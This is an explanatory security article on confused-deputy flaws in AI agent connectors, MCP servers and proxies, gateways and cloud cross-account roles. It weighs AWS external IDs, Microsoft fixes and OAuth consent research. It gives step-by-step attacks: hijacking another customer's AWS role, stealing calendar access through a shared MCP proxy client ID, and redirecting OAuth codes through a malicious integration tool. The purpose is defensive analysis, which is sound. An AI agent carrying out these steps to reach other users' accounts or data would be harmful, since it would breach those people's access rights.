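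Alternatively, the connector can keep its own credential and add a label that identifies whom it is acting for. Cloud providers use a label of this kind, the external ID, for outside services that work in customers' accounts. The invoice connector would send the label "ben", and the accounting system would need to know what Ben may read.

### No knowledge of the originator's rights

The accounting system has no record of Ben, and the connector has only his chat name. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when an agent crosses from one organization's systems to another's, the receiving service typically has no earlier basis for trusting the other side's identity provider, no common scheme for reading the scopes in a token, and no way to verify that a claimed chain of delegation is genuine. Agreement on such things is slow even within one government department. Karp and colleagues report that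 the US National Security Agency spent considerable time getting agreement on a set of attributes for the Department of Defense. The participants settled on 13, most of which concerned identity, such as a person's email address and names. Such attributes would help establish who Ben is, but not which invoices he may read.

The connector can do the checking itself by looking up the employee's department before each request and refusing any invoice from another department. In the invoice example, this would bring Ben's reach back to 100 on the day someone installs the check. But the check needs to know each person's department, which the staff directory records, and each folder's department, which only the accounting system records. The connector now holds copies of both, and these can become outdated when the original records change.

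Suppose two employees change department each month and nobody updates the connector's copy. After a year, 24 of the 200 entries are wrong, or 12%, if all the movers are different people. Each of them can still read 100 invoices she is no longer entitled to and cannot read the 100 she needs. Copying the directory every night limits the error to a day at most. If a developer saves work by taking the department from the first part of the invoice number, the check fails as soon as the accountants move invoice 7-031 to another folder without renumbering it. Karp and colleagues see the same difficulty wherever several domains keep records of the same users, since someone has to update all of them whenever a person joins, leaves or gets different rights.

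A check in the connector also fails to protect the data if someone can use the credential without going through it. In the older design of Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building in-house applications, an application could connect to a database with its maker's login, and publishing the application gave its users the connection too. The maker could add a filter to hide certain rows, but any user could build a second application on the same connection, without the filter, and see those rows. Microsoft's *Best security practices for Power Apps* calls this the least secure kind of connection and tells customers not to rely on filters there.

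The connector could instead check with the accounting system each time whether Ben may read 7-031. That would avoid the stale copy, but the accounting system would need an entry for Ben and an interface for such checks. The IT department chose a service account partly to avoid creating entries for all 200 employees.

### Pooled callers

Huang and colleagues found three ways in which MCP servers handle authorization. Some make no check. Many obtain authorization once, store the result and use it for every later call, regardless of who makes it. A smaller number tie authorization to the caller and ask again for each new caller. To measure how common the first two are, the researchers built a tool that traces a server's code from where it begins to execute a call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for a check along the way. Where the code contained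 a check but its effect was unclear, the tool sent test calls and recorded whether they succeeded. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization.

That percentage describes the servers' code, but an attacker also has to be able to reach the server. A server on one person's laptop may have no other callers to confuse with that person, although Huang and colleagues note that several agents and scripts on one machine often share a server. The figure also combines servers that never check with servers that check once, and only those that check once have the pooled authorization discussed here. A smaller examination of 87 popular open-source projects gives a closer measure of actual danger. The researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Others had already reported two of these.

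Giving each user a separate credential removes the pooling. The connector stores 200 tokens, each good for one department's folder, and uses Ben's token when Ben asks. If Ben asks for 7-031, the accounting system refuses. But the 200 tokens together still give the connector access to all 4,000 invoices, and it has to pick the right token for every request. Auth0, which sells a service for storing such tokens, says that when an agent has access to every user's credentials, a small programming mistake can pass the wrong user's identifier, or an attacker can trick the agent into requesting another user's credential. The user's identifier now designates a resource, the token, so a caller who can influence the identifier can cause the same confusion over tokens that previously arose over invoices. The separation also depends on how the connector ties each credential to its user in the first place,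 and mistakes there are a separate problem.

### Removing one condition at a time

The table takes the original connector, with all five conditions, and changes one of them.

| Condition removed | Example of the change | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials | Each employee signs in for every request | While her login lasts, the connector can do anything that she may do |
| Requests by name | The only command is "latest invoice of my department" | In a connector that also writes, callers can still supply improper values, such as a false amount |
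| A target that checks only the connector | The accounting system also checks the employee whom the connector names | A caller who gets the connector to name a colleague gets the colleague's access |
| No knowledge of the originator's rights | The connector looks up each employee's department | A stale entry opens one wrong folder, and a command that skips the lookup opens all 40 |
| Pooled callers | Each department gets its own connector and service account | Anyone who can reach another department's connector can read its 100 invoices |

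Every change in the table stops Ben's plain request for 7-031, so no single condition is harmless, but the size of the remaining exposure varies considerably. Skipping a lookup restores the full factor of forty, and it is an easy mistake to make. Huang and colleagues found that MCP servers have no fixed place for authorization checks and that developers scatter them across tool handlers, dispatch code and helper functions. A check on one command is therefore weak evidence that another command has one.

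Pooling is the only condition that a confused deputy does not require. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file even with a single user, and a connector with one caller is exposed whenever its credential allows more than that caller may do. In the invoice example, the credential has to exceed every caller's entitlement because of pooling. Separate connectors reduce Ben's factor to one, but the firm has to run 40 of them.

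### Connectors that are not exposed

Power Apps can also avoid the problem by using an explicit connection, in which each user authenticates to the database, Microsoft's SQL Server, with her own credentials. This usually happens in the background through Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The database administrator turns on row-level security, which limits each user to the rows she may see. If Ben's application requests Ana's rows, the database leaves them out.

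Two of the five conditions still hold in this design. Ben can name any row he likes, and the application has no record of what he may see. Neither causes harm, because the database identifies the user behind each request and applies its own rules rather than a copy of them. The database must be able to identify every user, which is simple when one company runs both sides on one identity service. A chat service and an accounting system from different vendors may have no shared way to identify users, and then someone has to build one.

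In January 2024, Microsoft also released a middle option, the secure implicit connection. The application still uses the maker's login, but users no longer receive the connection. They reach the database through a proxy that allows only the actions and tables the maker specified. The proxy serves only this application, so users can't use the connection through a second one. The limits Microsoft describes apply to actions and tables, so if all 4,000 invoices were in one table, the proxy alone would not separate Ben's from Ana's.

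The Navy case in Karp and colleagues' report gives an example, without a database login, of a connector that is not exposed. A user calls one service, which calls a second. Under one assumption the implementers considered, the second service accepts only requests that the user has signed herself. The first service then only routes requests and adds no authority of its own that a caller could misuse. Karp and colleagues object that the user has to trust the second service to enforce this rule, and that the rule severely limits how services can be combined. For instance, the first service could not send a follow-up query that the user had not signed.

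Whether a connector is exposed depends partly on its builders' choices. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, connectors use user authentication by default, and a maker who changes this setting gets a warning before publishing the agent.

### Agent gateways

Firms have good reasons to install an agent gateway. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes organizations that had dozens of MCP servers built by separate teams. Some servers had no authentication because their developers considered them internal, and others used one key for all callers. Nobody could set a common policy, compare the logs or cut off a departing employee in one step. A gateway lets a firm do all three in one place.

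A gateway pools tools as well as callers. Suppose the firm puts a contract archive and a personnel system behind the same gateway as the accounting system. Each of the three systems holds 4,000 records and has a service account that can read them all. Ben is entitled to his 100 invoices and to nothing in the other two systems. If the gateway doesn't check his rights, he can reach 12,000 records, 120 times his entitlement. To check properly, the gateway would need the rights of 200 employees in three domains, or 600 entries where the single connector needed 200, and each domain has its own rules and its own names for people.

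A caller's request to an MCP server names a tool as well as a record, but many servers don't check access to each tool separately. According to *AI Identity*, an agent that has authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool it offers, and a tool meant for harmless input can end up performing sensitive actions with the server's privileges. A break-in would also expose the permissions of all the tools at once. That would be theft rather than a confused deputy problem, but both risks come from concentrating permissions in one server.

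Little of this reaches the tools at the far end. Okta's *What is the AI last-mile problem?* describes regulated firms that place a gateway in front of all their resources. Each resource then authorizes a service account or a shared client, and every action looks the same in its log. Okta has an interest in the problem because it sells identity services, but its description agrees with what Huang and colleagues found in the architecture of MCP servers.

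A gateway need not treat every tool this way. Aklivity's *Secure Agent Access*, the documentation of one such product, shows a single address that leads to three sets of tools. The agent holds one credential, and the gateway's configuration determines whether the gateway forwards it unchanged, exchanges it for another token or uses a separate service credential for each target. The agent cannot tell which of these happens, so two tools that look alike to it can differ in exposure. Only someone who reads the gateway's configuration can find out which of them checks the user.

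## Outside services that act in a customer's cloud account

Firms that rent computing from a cloud provider often hire other companies to monitor it, for example to track spending or collect logs. The vendor's software reads data in each customer's account, so it is a connector, but it serves hundreds of firms rather than one firm's employees. A customer who exploits the confused deputy problem can get into another company's account. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a specific remedy, the external ID, and researchers have tested how well vendors apply it.

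### Roles and trust policies

An AWS account is an authority domain whose owner decides who may use the storage, servers and databases in it. The owner can create a role, which is a principal with permissions but no password or permanent key. A principal that is allowed to use the role calls AssumeRole and receives temporary credentials, which normally expire after an hour. The role's permissions policy defines what it may do, and its trust policy defines who may assume it.

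Suppose a cost-monitoring vendor has two customers, Alder and Birch. The vendor's software runs in account 999999999999, Alder's account is 111111111111, and Birch's is 222222222222. Alder's administrator creates a role named "cost-monitor" that can read usage and billing data, and writes a trust policy that names the vendor's account. The role's full name combines Alder's account number and the role name, and she enters it in the vendor's web portal. Every night the vendor's software calls AssumeRole with that full name, reads the data and updates Alder's dashboard. Birch sets up its account in the same way.

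The older practice was to give the vendor a permanent access key. AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) tells account owners to use roles instead, because a permanent key works for anyone who steals it.

Birch can attack Alder in four steps.

1. Birch works out the full name of Alder's role. Vendors often recommend one role name to all their customers, so Birch knows that part from its own set-up and needs only Alder's account number.
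2. Birch logs in to the vendor's portal and replaces the name of its own role with the name of Alder's.
3. The vendor's software calls AssumeRole with the new name. AWS finds that the call comes from account 999999999999, which Alder's trust policy allows, and returns credentials.
4. The software reads Alder's data and displays it on Birch's dashboard.

An attacker first needs the customer's account number and role name. These often leak in documentation, source code and screenshots, according to *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020), a post by the security-testing firm Praetorian. An attacker who has only the account number can guess role names with a public tool, and AWS records the failed guesses in the attacker's log, not the victim's.

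If Birch called AssumeRole from its own account, AWS would deny the request, because Alder's trust policy names only the vendor. NCC Group, a security consultancy, notes that anyone who learned the role's name could use it without such a restriction, but that the restriction is often not enough. All five conditions from the invoice connector hold here. The vendor can assume the role at any time, and Birch chooses the target by supplying a string. Alder's policy checks only the vendor's account, the vendor has no record of who owns which role, and one vendor account serves every customer. If the vendor has 500 customers, each can reach all 500 accounts through the vendor instead of only its own.

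### The external ID, step by step

An external ID is a string that the vendor sends with each AssumeRole call to show which customer it is working for.

1. When Alder signs up, the vendor generates a new ID, preferably a long random one, and stores it in Alder's customer record. Alder can read the ID in the portal but cannot change it.
2. Alder's administrator copies the ID into the role's trust policy as a condition. The policy now allows a call only if it comes from account 999999999999 and contains this ID.
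3. Alder enters the role's name in the portal, and the vendor tests the role before saving it.
4. For each later call, the vendor's software looks up the ID of the customer whose job it is running and sends that ID with the role's name.
5. AWS compares the ID in the call with the one in the trust policy and refuses the call if they differ.

If Birch now enters the name of Alder's role, the software sends Alder's role name with Birch's ID, and AWS refuses. In the original set-up AWS allowed a call if

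caller = *V*,

where *V* is the vendor's account. With the external ID it requires

caller = *V* and *x* = *x*(Alder),

where *x* is the ID in the call and *x*(Alder) is the one in Alder's trust policy. The defence works because the role name comes from whatever a customer typed, while *x* comes from the vendor's record of the customer who is logged in. Birch controls the role name but not *x*.

The test in step 3 needs two calls, one with the correct external ID and one without it. AWS ignores an external ID that the trust policy does not require, so a successful call with the correct ID does not prove that the policy contains the condition. If a vendor can assume a role without the correct ID, AWS tells the vendor not to store the role's name until the customer has corrected the policy. The table shows what happens when Birch enters a role's name.

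| The role's trust policy | Call without an ID | Call with Birch's ID | What the vendor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires Birch's ID | fails | succeeds | Save the role for Birch |
| Requires Alder's ID | fails | fails | Reject it |
| Requires no ID | succeeds | succeeds | Reject it until the owner adds the condition |

The last row protects a customer who forgot the condition. If Alder had left it out, a vendor that made only the second call would accept Birch's claim to Alder's role.

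The ID removes one condition for the confused deputy problem, that the target checks only the connector, because Alder's policy now also checks whom the vendor is acting for. The two-call test partly removes another, the vendor's ignorance of its customers' rights. Only someone who can edit a role's trust policy can add Birch's ID to it, so if a role passes the test, its owner agreed to let Birch use it.

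The external ID does not remove the standing credentials, the requests by name or the pooled callers. An intruder who takes over the vendor's software gets the IDs along with the role names, as the Drift thieves got the tokens. The ID also identifies only the firm, so if Alder's role can read the payroll files, the ID does not stop an Alder employee with a login to the vendor's portal from reading them there.

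### Does the ID have to be secret?

AWS does not consider the external ID a secret. Its activity log, CloudTrail, records the ID in clear text. Panther, a security vendor, agrees that IDs only have to be unique.

This is right under the scheme above, because Birch could not use Alder's ID even if it learned it. The portal has no field for the ID, and a call from Birch's own account fails because that account is not the vendor's. The hidden value that protects web forms against cross-site request forgery has to be unpredictable because the attacker composes the whole request, whereas in the cross-account case the vendor's software composes it.

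If customers can choose the ID, the argument fails. Birch enters Alder's role name and ID, the software sends both, and AWS finds that they match. The ID then works like a password, but it appears in log files. Some vendors suggest a default value that most customers keep, so Birch doesn't have to discover Alder's ID.

A vendor might let customers choose IDs but refuse one that another customer already has. That protects Alder only while Alder is a customer. If Alder cancels the service and forgets to delete the role, Birch can claim the old ID. Birch also learns from a refusal that its guess was correct.

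Praetorian disagrees with AWS about secrecy and recommends that vendors treat the external ID like a private key. It argues that an attacker may find a flaw, such as server-side request forgery, that lets her make the vendor's server send an AssumeRole call she has written, for which she needs only a role name and an ID. This is a fair argument for keeping IDs out of web pages and logs, but secrecy is a second barrier. It doesn't fix a portal that accepts IDs from customers, and it is hard to maintain because the vendor's own CloudTrail log contains the role names and IDs of all its customers.

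### Tests of vendors and of customers' policies

For the 2020 post, Praetorian tested 90 vendors that connect to customers' AWS accounts through roles. It left out vendors that accept only access keys. The testers checked whether a customer could set or change the external ID in the vendor's portal. If the page showed the ID as fixed, they changed the value in the browser's request to the vendor's server and checked whether the server accepted it. When they could change an ID, they opened a second account with the same vendor to see whether another safeguard blocked the attack.

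Of the 90 vendors, 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% had a correct page, but their server accepted an altered ID. The two groups made up 52% of the vendors, or about 47. Many in the second group understood the purpose of the ID but still failed, usually because the form for creating or editing an account link sent the ID back to the server with the other values. Most of the vendors sold cloud security, and many had paid for security tests for years.

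Praetorian withheld the vendors' names to give them time to make repairs, so outsiders cannot check the results. The firm also sells security testing, and the sample was not random. The figures are good evidence that the mistake was common among vendors in 2020, but they don't show how common it is now.

The damage would have depended on the vendor's permissions. A vendor that reads only billing data exposes little, and Praetorian rates that risk as low to medium. Vendors of backup, data analysis or automatic repairs can often copy or change data, and some have administrator rights. In those cases Praetorian rates the flaw as high or critical. It also warns that a customer would find the attack very difficult to detect. The attacker's calls come from the same vendor account as the legitimate nightly ones.

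As a common safeguard, vendors refused any AWS account that another customer had already linked. Praetorian describes two ways around this. An attacker can use cross-site request forgery to make a victim's browser delete the link, which frees the account for a new registration. More likely, a trial ends and the customer removes the account from the vendor's portal but leaves the role in AWS, where the vendor cannot delete it because it belongs to the customer. The safeguard gives the vendor only a crude record of which customer owns which account, which goes out of date like the invoice connector's copy of the staff directory.

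Some vendors had let customers edit the ID for convenience, since a company with 50 or more AWS accounts prefers one ID for all of them. But role names are usually identical across those accounts too, so an attacker who obtains the shared ID from a poorly guarded test account can use it for the account with the most important data.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined roles in customers' accounts whose trust policies name the AWS accounts of known vendors, using September 2024 data from a sample of thousands of organizations. The average organization had 10.2 such roles (median 3) for 2.4 vendors (median 2). Ten percent of the roles gave the vendor access to all the data in the account or enough permission to take the account over. Two percent did not enforce an external ID. If that share holds for the average organization, there is about one unprotected role for every five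 organizations.

The 2% does not show that vendors had largely repaired their portals since 2020. A vendor that lets customers edit their IDs fails Praetorian's test, but its customers' roles still pass Datadog's if their policies contain an ID. Datadog also counted a condition as enforcement if it used AWS's pattern-matching operator, even though a pattern can be loose enough to accept any ID. Datadog sampled its own customers, who may be more careful than others.

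Newer figures on missing external IDs are hard to find. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, lists the main results of Datadog's next edition, none of which concern external IDs. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) does not report the share either. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 53% of organizations have what it calls toxic external access, a much broader category than a missing external ID.

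One reason may be the number of roles. A practitioner at the security firm Plerion describes finding thousands of roles in a single AWS account while looking for outside access. Most of the roles that outsiders could assume were vendor integrations. SANS, which trains security staff, says that keeping customers apart is ultimately the vendor's responsibility, though customers can make an attack less likely. Praetorian advises customers to test a vendor's sign-up process. Alder can do this by trying to change its external ID in the portal.

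### Keys and separate accounts

Praetorian also questions whether roles are always better than keys. If Alder gives the vendor an access key instead of a role name, Birch cannot register Alder's account without first stealing the key. The key both identifies the account and proves the right to use it, which removes the condition that callers name their target with a string. The drawback is that the vendor's database then holds a permanent credential. Praetorian prefers to combine the two. The customer supplies a key that can only assume a role, and the trust policy accepts the key only from the vendor's own network, so a thief who copies the key cannot use it elsewhere.

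Praetorian reports that Google's and Microsoft's clouds always require a key from the customer for such access, and that trust without a key is AWS's own design. Alibaba Cloud, however, offers the same combination of roles and external IDs as AWS.

A vendor can instead run a separate AWS account for each customer. Alder's trust policy then names an account that works only for Alder, and Birch's portal controls a different one. Customers no longer share a calling account, so the vendor needs no external ID as long as it never assigns an account to a second customer. But it must operate 500 accounts, much as the firm in the invoice example would have to run 40 connectors.

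### The provider's own services as deputies

Cloud providers also run connectors themselves. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* distinguishes the cross-account case, in which the deputy is an outside vendor, from the cross-service case, in which it is one of AWS's own services. In the cross-service case, for example, a logging service may write records into a customer's storage if the customer names the service in the storage folder's policy. The service uses the same identity for all AWS customers.

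Suppose Alder allows the logging service to write to its storage folder. Birch sets up the same service in its own account and names Alder's folder as the destination. The service has permission to write there, so it adds Birch's records to Alder's. Alder pays to store them and can no longer rely on its logs in an investigation.

AWS can repair this without an external ID, because it authenticated Birch when Birch set up the service and therefore knows on whose behalf the service is acting. When the service writes to the folder, its request can contain two further values. The source account is the number of the account for which it acts, and the source resource is the full name of the particular item, here a logging configuration, that caused the request. Alder adds a condition on one or both to the folder's policy:

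- With the source account set to 111111111111, the service can write to the folder only on behalf of something in Alder's account.
- With the source resource set to one logging configuration, a second configuration in Alder's own account cannot write there either.

Like the external ID, these conditions make the target check more than the connector. They are harder to get wrong because AWS fills in the values and customers can't enter them. But Alder has to add the condition, and the service has to report the source. The source-resource condition also takes more upkeep, because the policy has to change whenever someone replaces the logging configuration with one that has a different name.

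An organization with many accounts can write such a rule once, in a resource control policy, which applies to resources in all of its accounts. Datadog found in its 2026 study that 0.4% of organizations use resource control policies to limit access by source, network or organization, up from 0.1% in 2025. Counting all methods of setting such limits, the share is 55%. But Datadog counts a policy if it contains any of 15 condition keys, and only three of them restrict the account or organization for which a service acts. Most of the others limit which principals, networks or resources a request may involve, so the 55% is a poor measure of protection against confused services.

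### A check that missed a misspelled field

Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) shows what can happen when customers rely on the service to do the checking. Customers use AppSync to build the interfaces through which applications reach their data. A customer defines a data source and names a role for AppSync to assume to read it. The role's trust policy names AppSync.

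AppSync was supposed to reject a role from a different account, but its check found the request field naming the role only if the field's label had the usual capitalization. When the researchers changed the capitalization, the check missed the field, but AppSync still used the role. They could then create data sources in their own account that used roles in another account to read data. According to their statement in SC Media, an attacker could have reached any resource accessible to a role that trusted AppSync, in any account.

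The Record's *Amazon addresses vulnerability affecting AWS AppSync* reports that the researchers found and reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, AWS reproduced it the next day, and AWS released a fix by 6 September. AWS (2022) examined its logs back to the service's launch and found that the only activity of this kind was between accounts that the researcher owned. Only AWS has those logs, but it stated without qualification that no customer was affected.

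AppSync checked whether the customer was entitled to the role, but a single parsing error allowed the access that the check was meant to prevent. A source-account condition in the role's trust policy would have been an independent second check, provided that AppSync reported the attacker's account number in its calls.

### A connector service that Azure's customers shared

In August 2025, Haakon Holm Gulbrandsrud of the Norwegian firm Binary Security described a more serious case in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. When a customer organization, which Azure calls a tenant, builds an automated workflow that reaches another system, Azure often creates a resource called an API Connection to store the login for that system. The system may be a database, a store of passwords and keys, or an outside product such as Salesforce.

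All tenants' connections ran through one shared service. Customers could reach it through Azure Resource Manager, the interface for managing everything in Azure (The Hacker News, 2025). According to an advisory from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, an attacker with only contributor rights (permission to manage a resource) on any one API Connection could use an undocumented operation, DynamicInvoke, to act through connections in other tenants. Gulbrandsrud (2025) writes in *Azure's Weakest Link* that anyone could fully compromise any other connection worldwide, including connections to other tenants' key stores.

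ADGM reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw by blocking path traversal patterns, which shows how the attacker reached the victim's connection. Path traversal means putting steps such as "../" into an address so that it leads out of the intended folder and into a neighbouring one. The attacker's address began with a connection she had rights to but led to someone else's. The shared service then used the login stored in the victim's connection.

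Microsoft paid Gulbrandsrud $40,000. ADGM gives the disclosure date as 7 April 2025. That is more likely the date he reported to Microsoft than the date of publication, since he wrote on 20 August that he could now reveal the details.

Blocking certain patterns removes none of the five conditions. It limits the names that a caller can supply, which is the repair that Hardy rejected for the compiler, and ADGM notes continuing concern that attackers might get around it. A filter on names has to interpret each name exactly as the program behind it does. In AppSync, one part overlooked a field that another part used, and in Azure, Microsoft checked a different address from the one the service reached.

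NetSPI, another security firm, found that attackers could also have crossed between tenants through the shared service behind Microsoft's Power Platform Connectors. Microsoft fixed the flaw quickly.

Azure customers had fewer ways to protect themselves than AWS customers. Alder can add an external ID or a source account to its policies, but a victim of the API Connections flaw had no comparable policy to change, because the target system received the login that the victim had stored to access it. Vectra AI's *Azure's Hidden Operators* classifies the case as a cross-tenant confused deputy and notes that a customer's only way to opt out of such deputies is often to stop using the service.

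## Linking a user's accounts through a shared connector

If a connector stores a separate credential for each user, callers no longer share one account in the target domain, but the connector must file every credential under the right user. It gets the credentials through the OAuth flow, in which the user's browser carries messages between the connector and the target's authorization server. An attacker can interfere with those messages and cause the connector to file one user's token under another user's name, before anyone has asked it to fetch or change anything. The target domain cannot detect the mistake, because the token is genuine.

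### A proxy with one client ID

An MCP proxy is an MCP server that gives AI applications access to another company's service, such as a calendar. It takes part in two OAuth flows, one inside the other. In the outer flow, the AI application is the client, and the proxy issues the code and token. In the inner flow, the proxy is the client, and the calendar company's authorization server issues a separate code and token.

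Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack that works when four conditions hold at once:

1. The proxy has one static client ID at the calendar company and uses it for every AI application.
2. The proxy allows dynamic client registration. Any program can send it a name and a redirect address and immediately receive a client ID of its own.
3. The calendar's authorization server sets a cookie after a user's first approval and does not ask her about the same client ID again.
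4. The proxy does not ask the user to approve each AI application before it sends her browser on to the calendar company.

Developers have ordinary reasons for the first three. The calendar company may not offer automatic registration, so the proxy's developer registers once by hand. The developer cannot list in advance all the desktop programs and code editors that will connect, and users dislike answering the same question twice.

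Suppose Ana has linked her assistant to her calendar through such a proxy. The attack then runs as follows:

1. When Ana linked the assistant, she logged in to the calendar company and approved the proxy.
2. The calendar's authorization server set a cookie in her browser that records her consent to the proxy's client ID.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving a redirect address on the attacker's own server, and sends Ana a link that starts the outer flow for this client.
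4. Ana clicks. The proxy sends her browser on to the calendar company with its static client ID, and the browser still has the cookie.
5. The calendar's authorization server reads the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The proxy completes the inner flow, issues a code of its own for the outer flow and sends Ana's browser with it to the attacker's redirect address.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for an access token to the proxy.
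8. The attacker can now use the calendar as Ana.

Ana clicked one link and was not asked for consent. The calendar company applied its rule correctly, since she had already approved the client ID in the request, but every application behind the proxy shares that ID. The proxy holds her calendar token and uses it to serve the attacker's requests without giving the attacker the token, which makes the proxy a confused deputy in the strict sense.

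Two protections in the OAuth flow do not help. The redirect address check passes because the attacker registered the address. PKCE, in which the client sends the hash of a random string at the start and the string itself when redeeming the code, protects the code only from people who did not begin the flow. Here the attacker began it and has the string.

### Consent for each client

Only the proxy can tell the applications apart, so the fix has to be made there. The guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and to check it before starting the inner flow. Recording only that the user has consented would repeat the calendar company's mistake one step earlier. If the proxy keeps the record in a cookie, it has to sign the cookie and tie it to one client ID, or else approving one application could admit them all.

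The consent page has to name the application, list the calendar permissions it would get and show the redirect address. The address matters because an attacker can register under any name, even a well-known assistant's. The proxy also has to stop other sites from submitting the page's form or displaying the page inside their own. Otherwise an attacker's site could get Ana's approval without her understanding what she had clicked.

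Even if the proxy asks Ana to approve every new client, an attacker can reuse the ID of an assistant she has already approved and change only the redirect address, where the code is sent. The proxy must therefore require the address to match the registered one exactly, without patterns or wildcards, and refuse any change that does not come with a new registration.

According to the guidance, the proxy must store the state value for the inner flow only after the user has approved, immediately before it sends her browser to the calendar company. If the proxy stored the value when it first displayed the consent page, a browser that had only opened the page would pass the check on return, so an attacker who could send Ana's browser straight to the calendar company would no longer need her approval. The proxy should also delete each value after one use and let it expire quickly, for instance after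 ten minutes.

*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flaw in general terms as shared consent. It is a draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, and would extend the IETF's existing security guidance. The latest revision, number 03, dates from July 2026 and expires in January 2027 unless another replaces it. The draft calls the connector a broker. The attack requires only a broker with a single registration at the authorization server and two applications behind it, one honest and one malicious. The broker does not have to use OAuth with those applications.

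The draft requires a broker to do at least one of two things. It can show its own consent screen for each application, as in the MCP guidance, or it can register each application separately with the authorization server, so that the server asks the user about each one. With separate registrations the user sees at most one consent screen per link, while with the broker's own screen the user may see two. But separate registrations take more work, since a broker with 30 applications and 20 services would need 600 of them instead of 20. Neither option requires changes at the authorization server. The draft also lets applications under common control, such as those of one firm, share a registration and a consent decision, because the user is trusting a single party.

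### Dynamic registration and its replacement

The MCP rules on registration have changed several times. The first release, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers, according to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth and recommended dynamic registration. The November 2025 revision preferred Client ID Metadata Documents and made dynamic registration a fallback. The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration.

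With a metadata document, the client's ID is a web address where the authorization server fetches a description of the client. An attacker can no longer create an anonymous ID by sending one request, and the server can set rules about which domains it trusts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* lists the risks of this method. The server fetches addresses that strangers supply, which exposes it to server-side request forgery. Desktop programs usually receive their authorization codes at an address on the user's own machine, where another program can pose as the approved one. The metadata document alone cannot prevent that, so the server must display the redirect address's host name and should warn the user when the client has only local addresses.

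Model Context Protocol notes that the attack still applies to proxies that support dynamic registration, even though dynamic registration is deprecated. Replacing dynamic registration does not remove the other three conditions. An attacker can publish a metadata document on their own domain, and the calendar company will still see only the proxy's client ID. The July 2026 rule requires a proxy with a static ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client. The IETF draft's requirement is safer to follow because it covers every application behind the broker, however it registered.

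Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. The researchers excluded duplicates, servers that failed and servers behind corporate access controls, and tested the remaining 119 in full. Of the 119, 81 (68%) obtained the user's authorization at a further service, as the calendar proxy does. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw related to dynamic registration. The researchers chose only servers that offer dynamic registration, so the 96.6% figure does not cover those where developers register by hand. It also covers a whole category of flaws, so it does not show on how many servers an attacker could complete all eight steps. Dynamic registration was evidently still in wide use when the study appeared in May 2026, half a year after it became a fallback.

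### Three bindings in a connection

The proxy attack mixes up applications. An integration platform has more to keep apart, since it links many users to many tools, often for many agents. It stores each token *k* in a connection, which Luo and colleagues write in their 2025 talk as a triple of tool, agent and user, here (*t*, *a*, *u*). The connection is correct if

- *t* is the tool whose authorization server issued *k*,
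- *a* is the agent for which the account's owner gave consent, and
- *u* is the account's owner.

The platform has to keep all three facts bound together while the browser moves between several sites, and an attacker needs to break only one of the bindings.

| Attack | Binding that fails while linking | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tool account takeover | tool | The victim's tool account, linked to the attacker's platform account |
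| Cross-tool request forgery | tool | The attacker's tool account, linked to the victim's platform account |
| Cross-user session fixation | user | The victim's tool account, linked to the attacker's platform account |
| Client ID confusion | agent | The victim's tool account, open to the attacker's agent |
| Cross-agent account takeover | agent and tool | The victim's account at a tool that belongs to another agent |

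The research papers and the IETF draft call the cross-tool attacks "cross-app" and "cross-toolkit" as well.

The cross-tool attacks exist because integration platforms reverse the usual trust between the parties to OAuth. Luo, Wang and colleagues explain in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025) that OAuth normally has one well-known authorization server and many unknown clients. On an integration platform, the well-known company runs the client, and unknown developers supply the tools and their authorization servers. The platform's review of new tools offers weak protection because a tool's authorization server runs on the developer's own machines and can behave properly until the review is over. Some platforms also let developers share an unreviewed tool by private link.

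### Takeover through a malicious tool

Suppose Ana has linked her storage account to a workflow platform, and an attacker publishes a recipe finder there.

1. Ana starts to link the recipe finder. The platform records "recipe finder" in her session and sends her browser to the tool's authorization address with a fresh state value.
2. The attacker's server at that address redirects the browser to the storage company's authorization server. The new request contains the platform's client ID and redirect address for the storage tool, and the same state value.
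3. Ana approved the platform at the storage company earlier, so the authorization server may not ask again. It sends her browser back to the platform with a code.
4. The platform checks the state value, which matches. Her session says "recipe finder", so the platform sends the code to the recipe finder's token address, which belongs to the attacker.
5. The attacker starts to link a storage account under their own platform login and substitutes Ana's code for their own. The platform redeems it and stores the token for Ana's files under the attacker's login.

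The storage company would refuse the code if the attacker presented it, because the attacker lacks the platform's client secret. But in step 5 the platform uses that secret on the attacker's behalf. Both standard checks have passed by then, since the storage company matched the redirect address and the platform matched the state value. Luo and colleagues consider the result equivalent to taking over the account, because platforms usually request every permission a tool offers.

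The platform could have noticed in step 4 that the browser returned to the storage tool's redirect address while the session named the recipe finder. Würtele and colleagues stress in the July 2026 revision that a separate redirect address for each tool helps only if the platform makes this comparison.

Identifying the tool from the redirect address alone is also unsafe, because it allows cross-tool request forgery. The attacker obtains a code for their own storage account. When Ana links the recipe finder, the attacker's server sends her browser directly to the platform's redirect address for the storage tool, with that code and her state value. The platform then links her login to the attacker's storage account. If she has a workflow that saves her email attachments to storage, it now saves them to the attacker's account.

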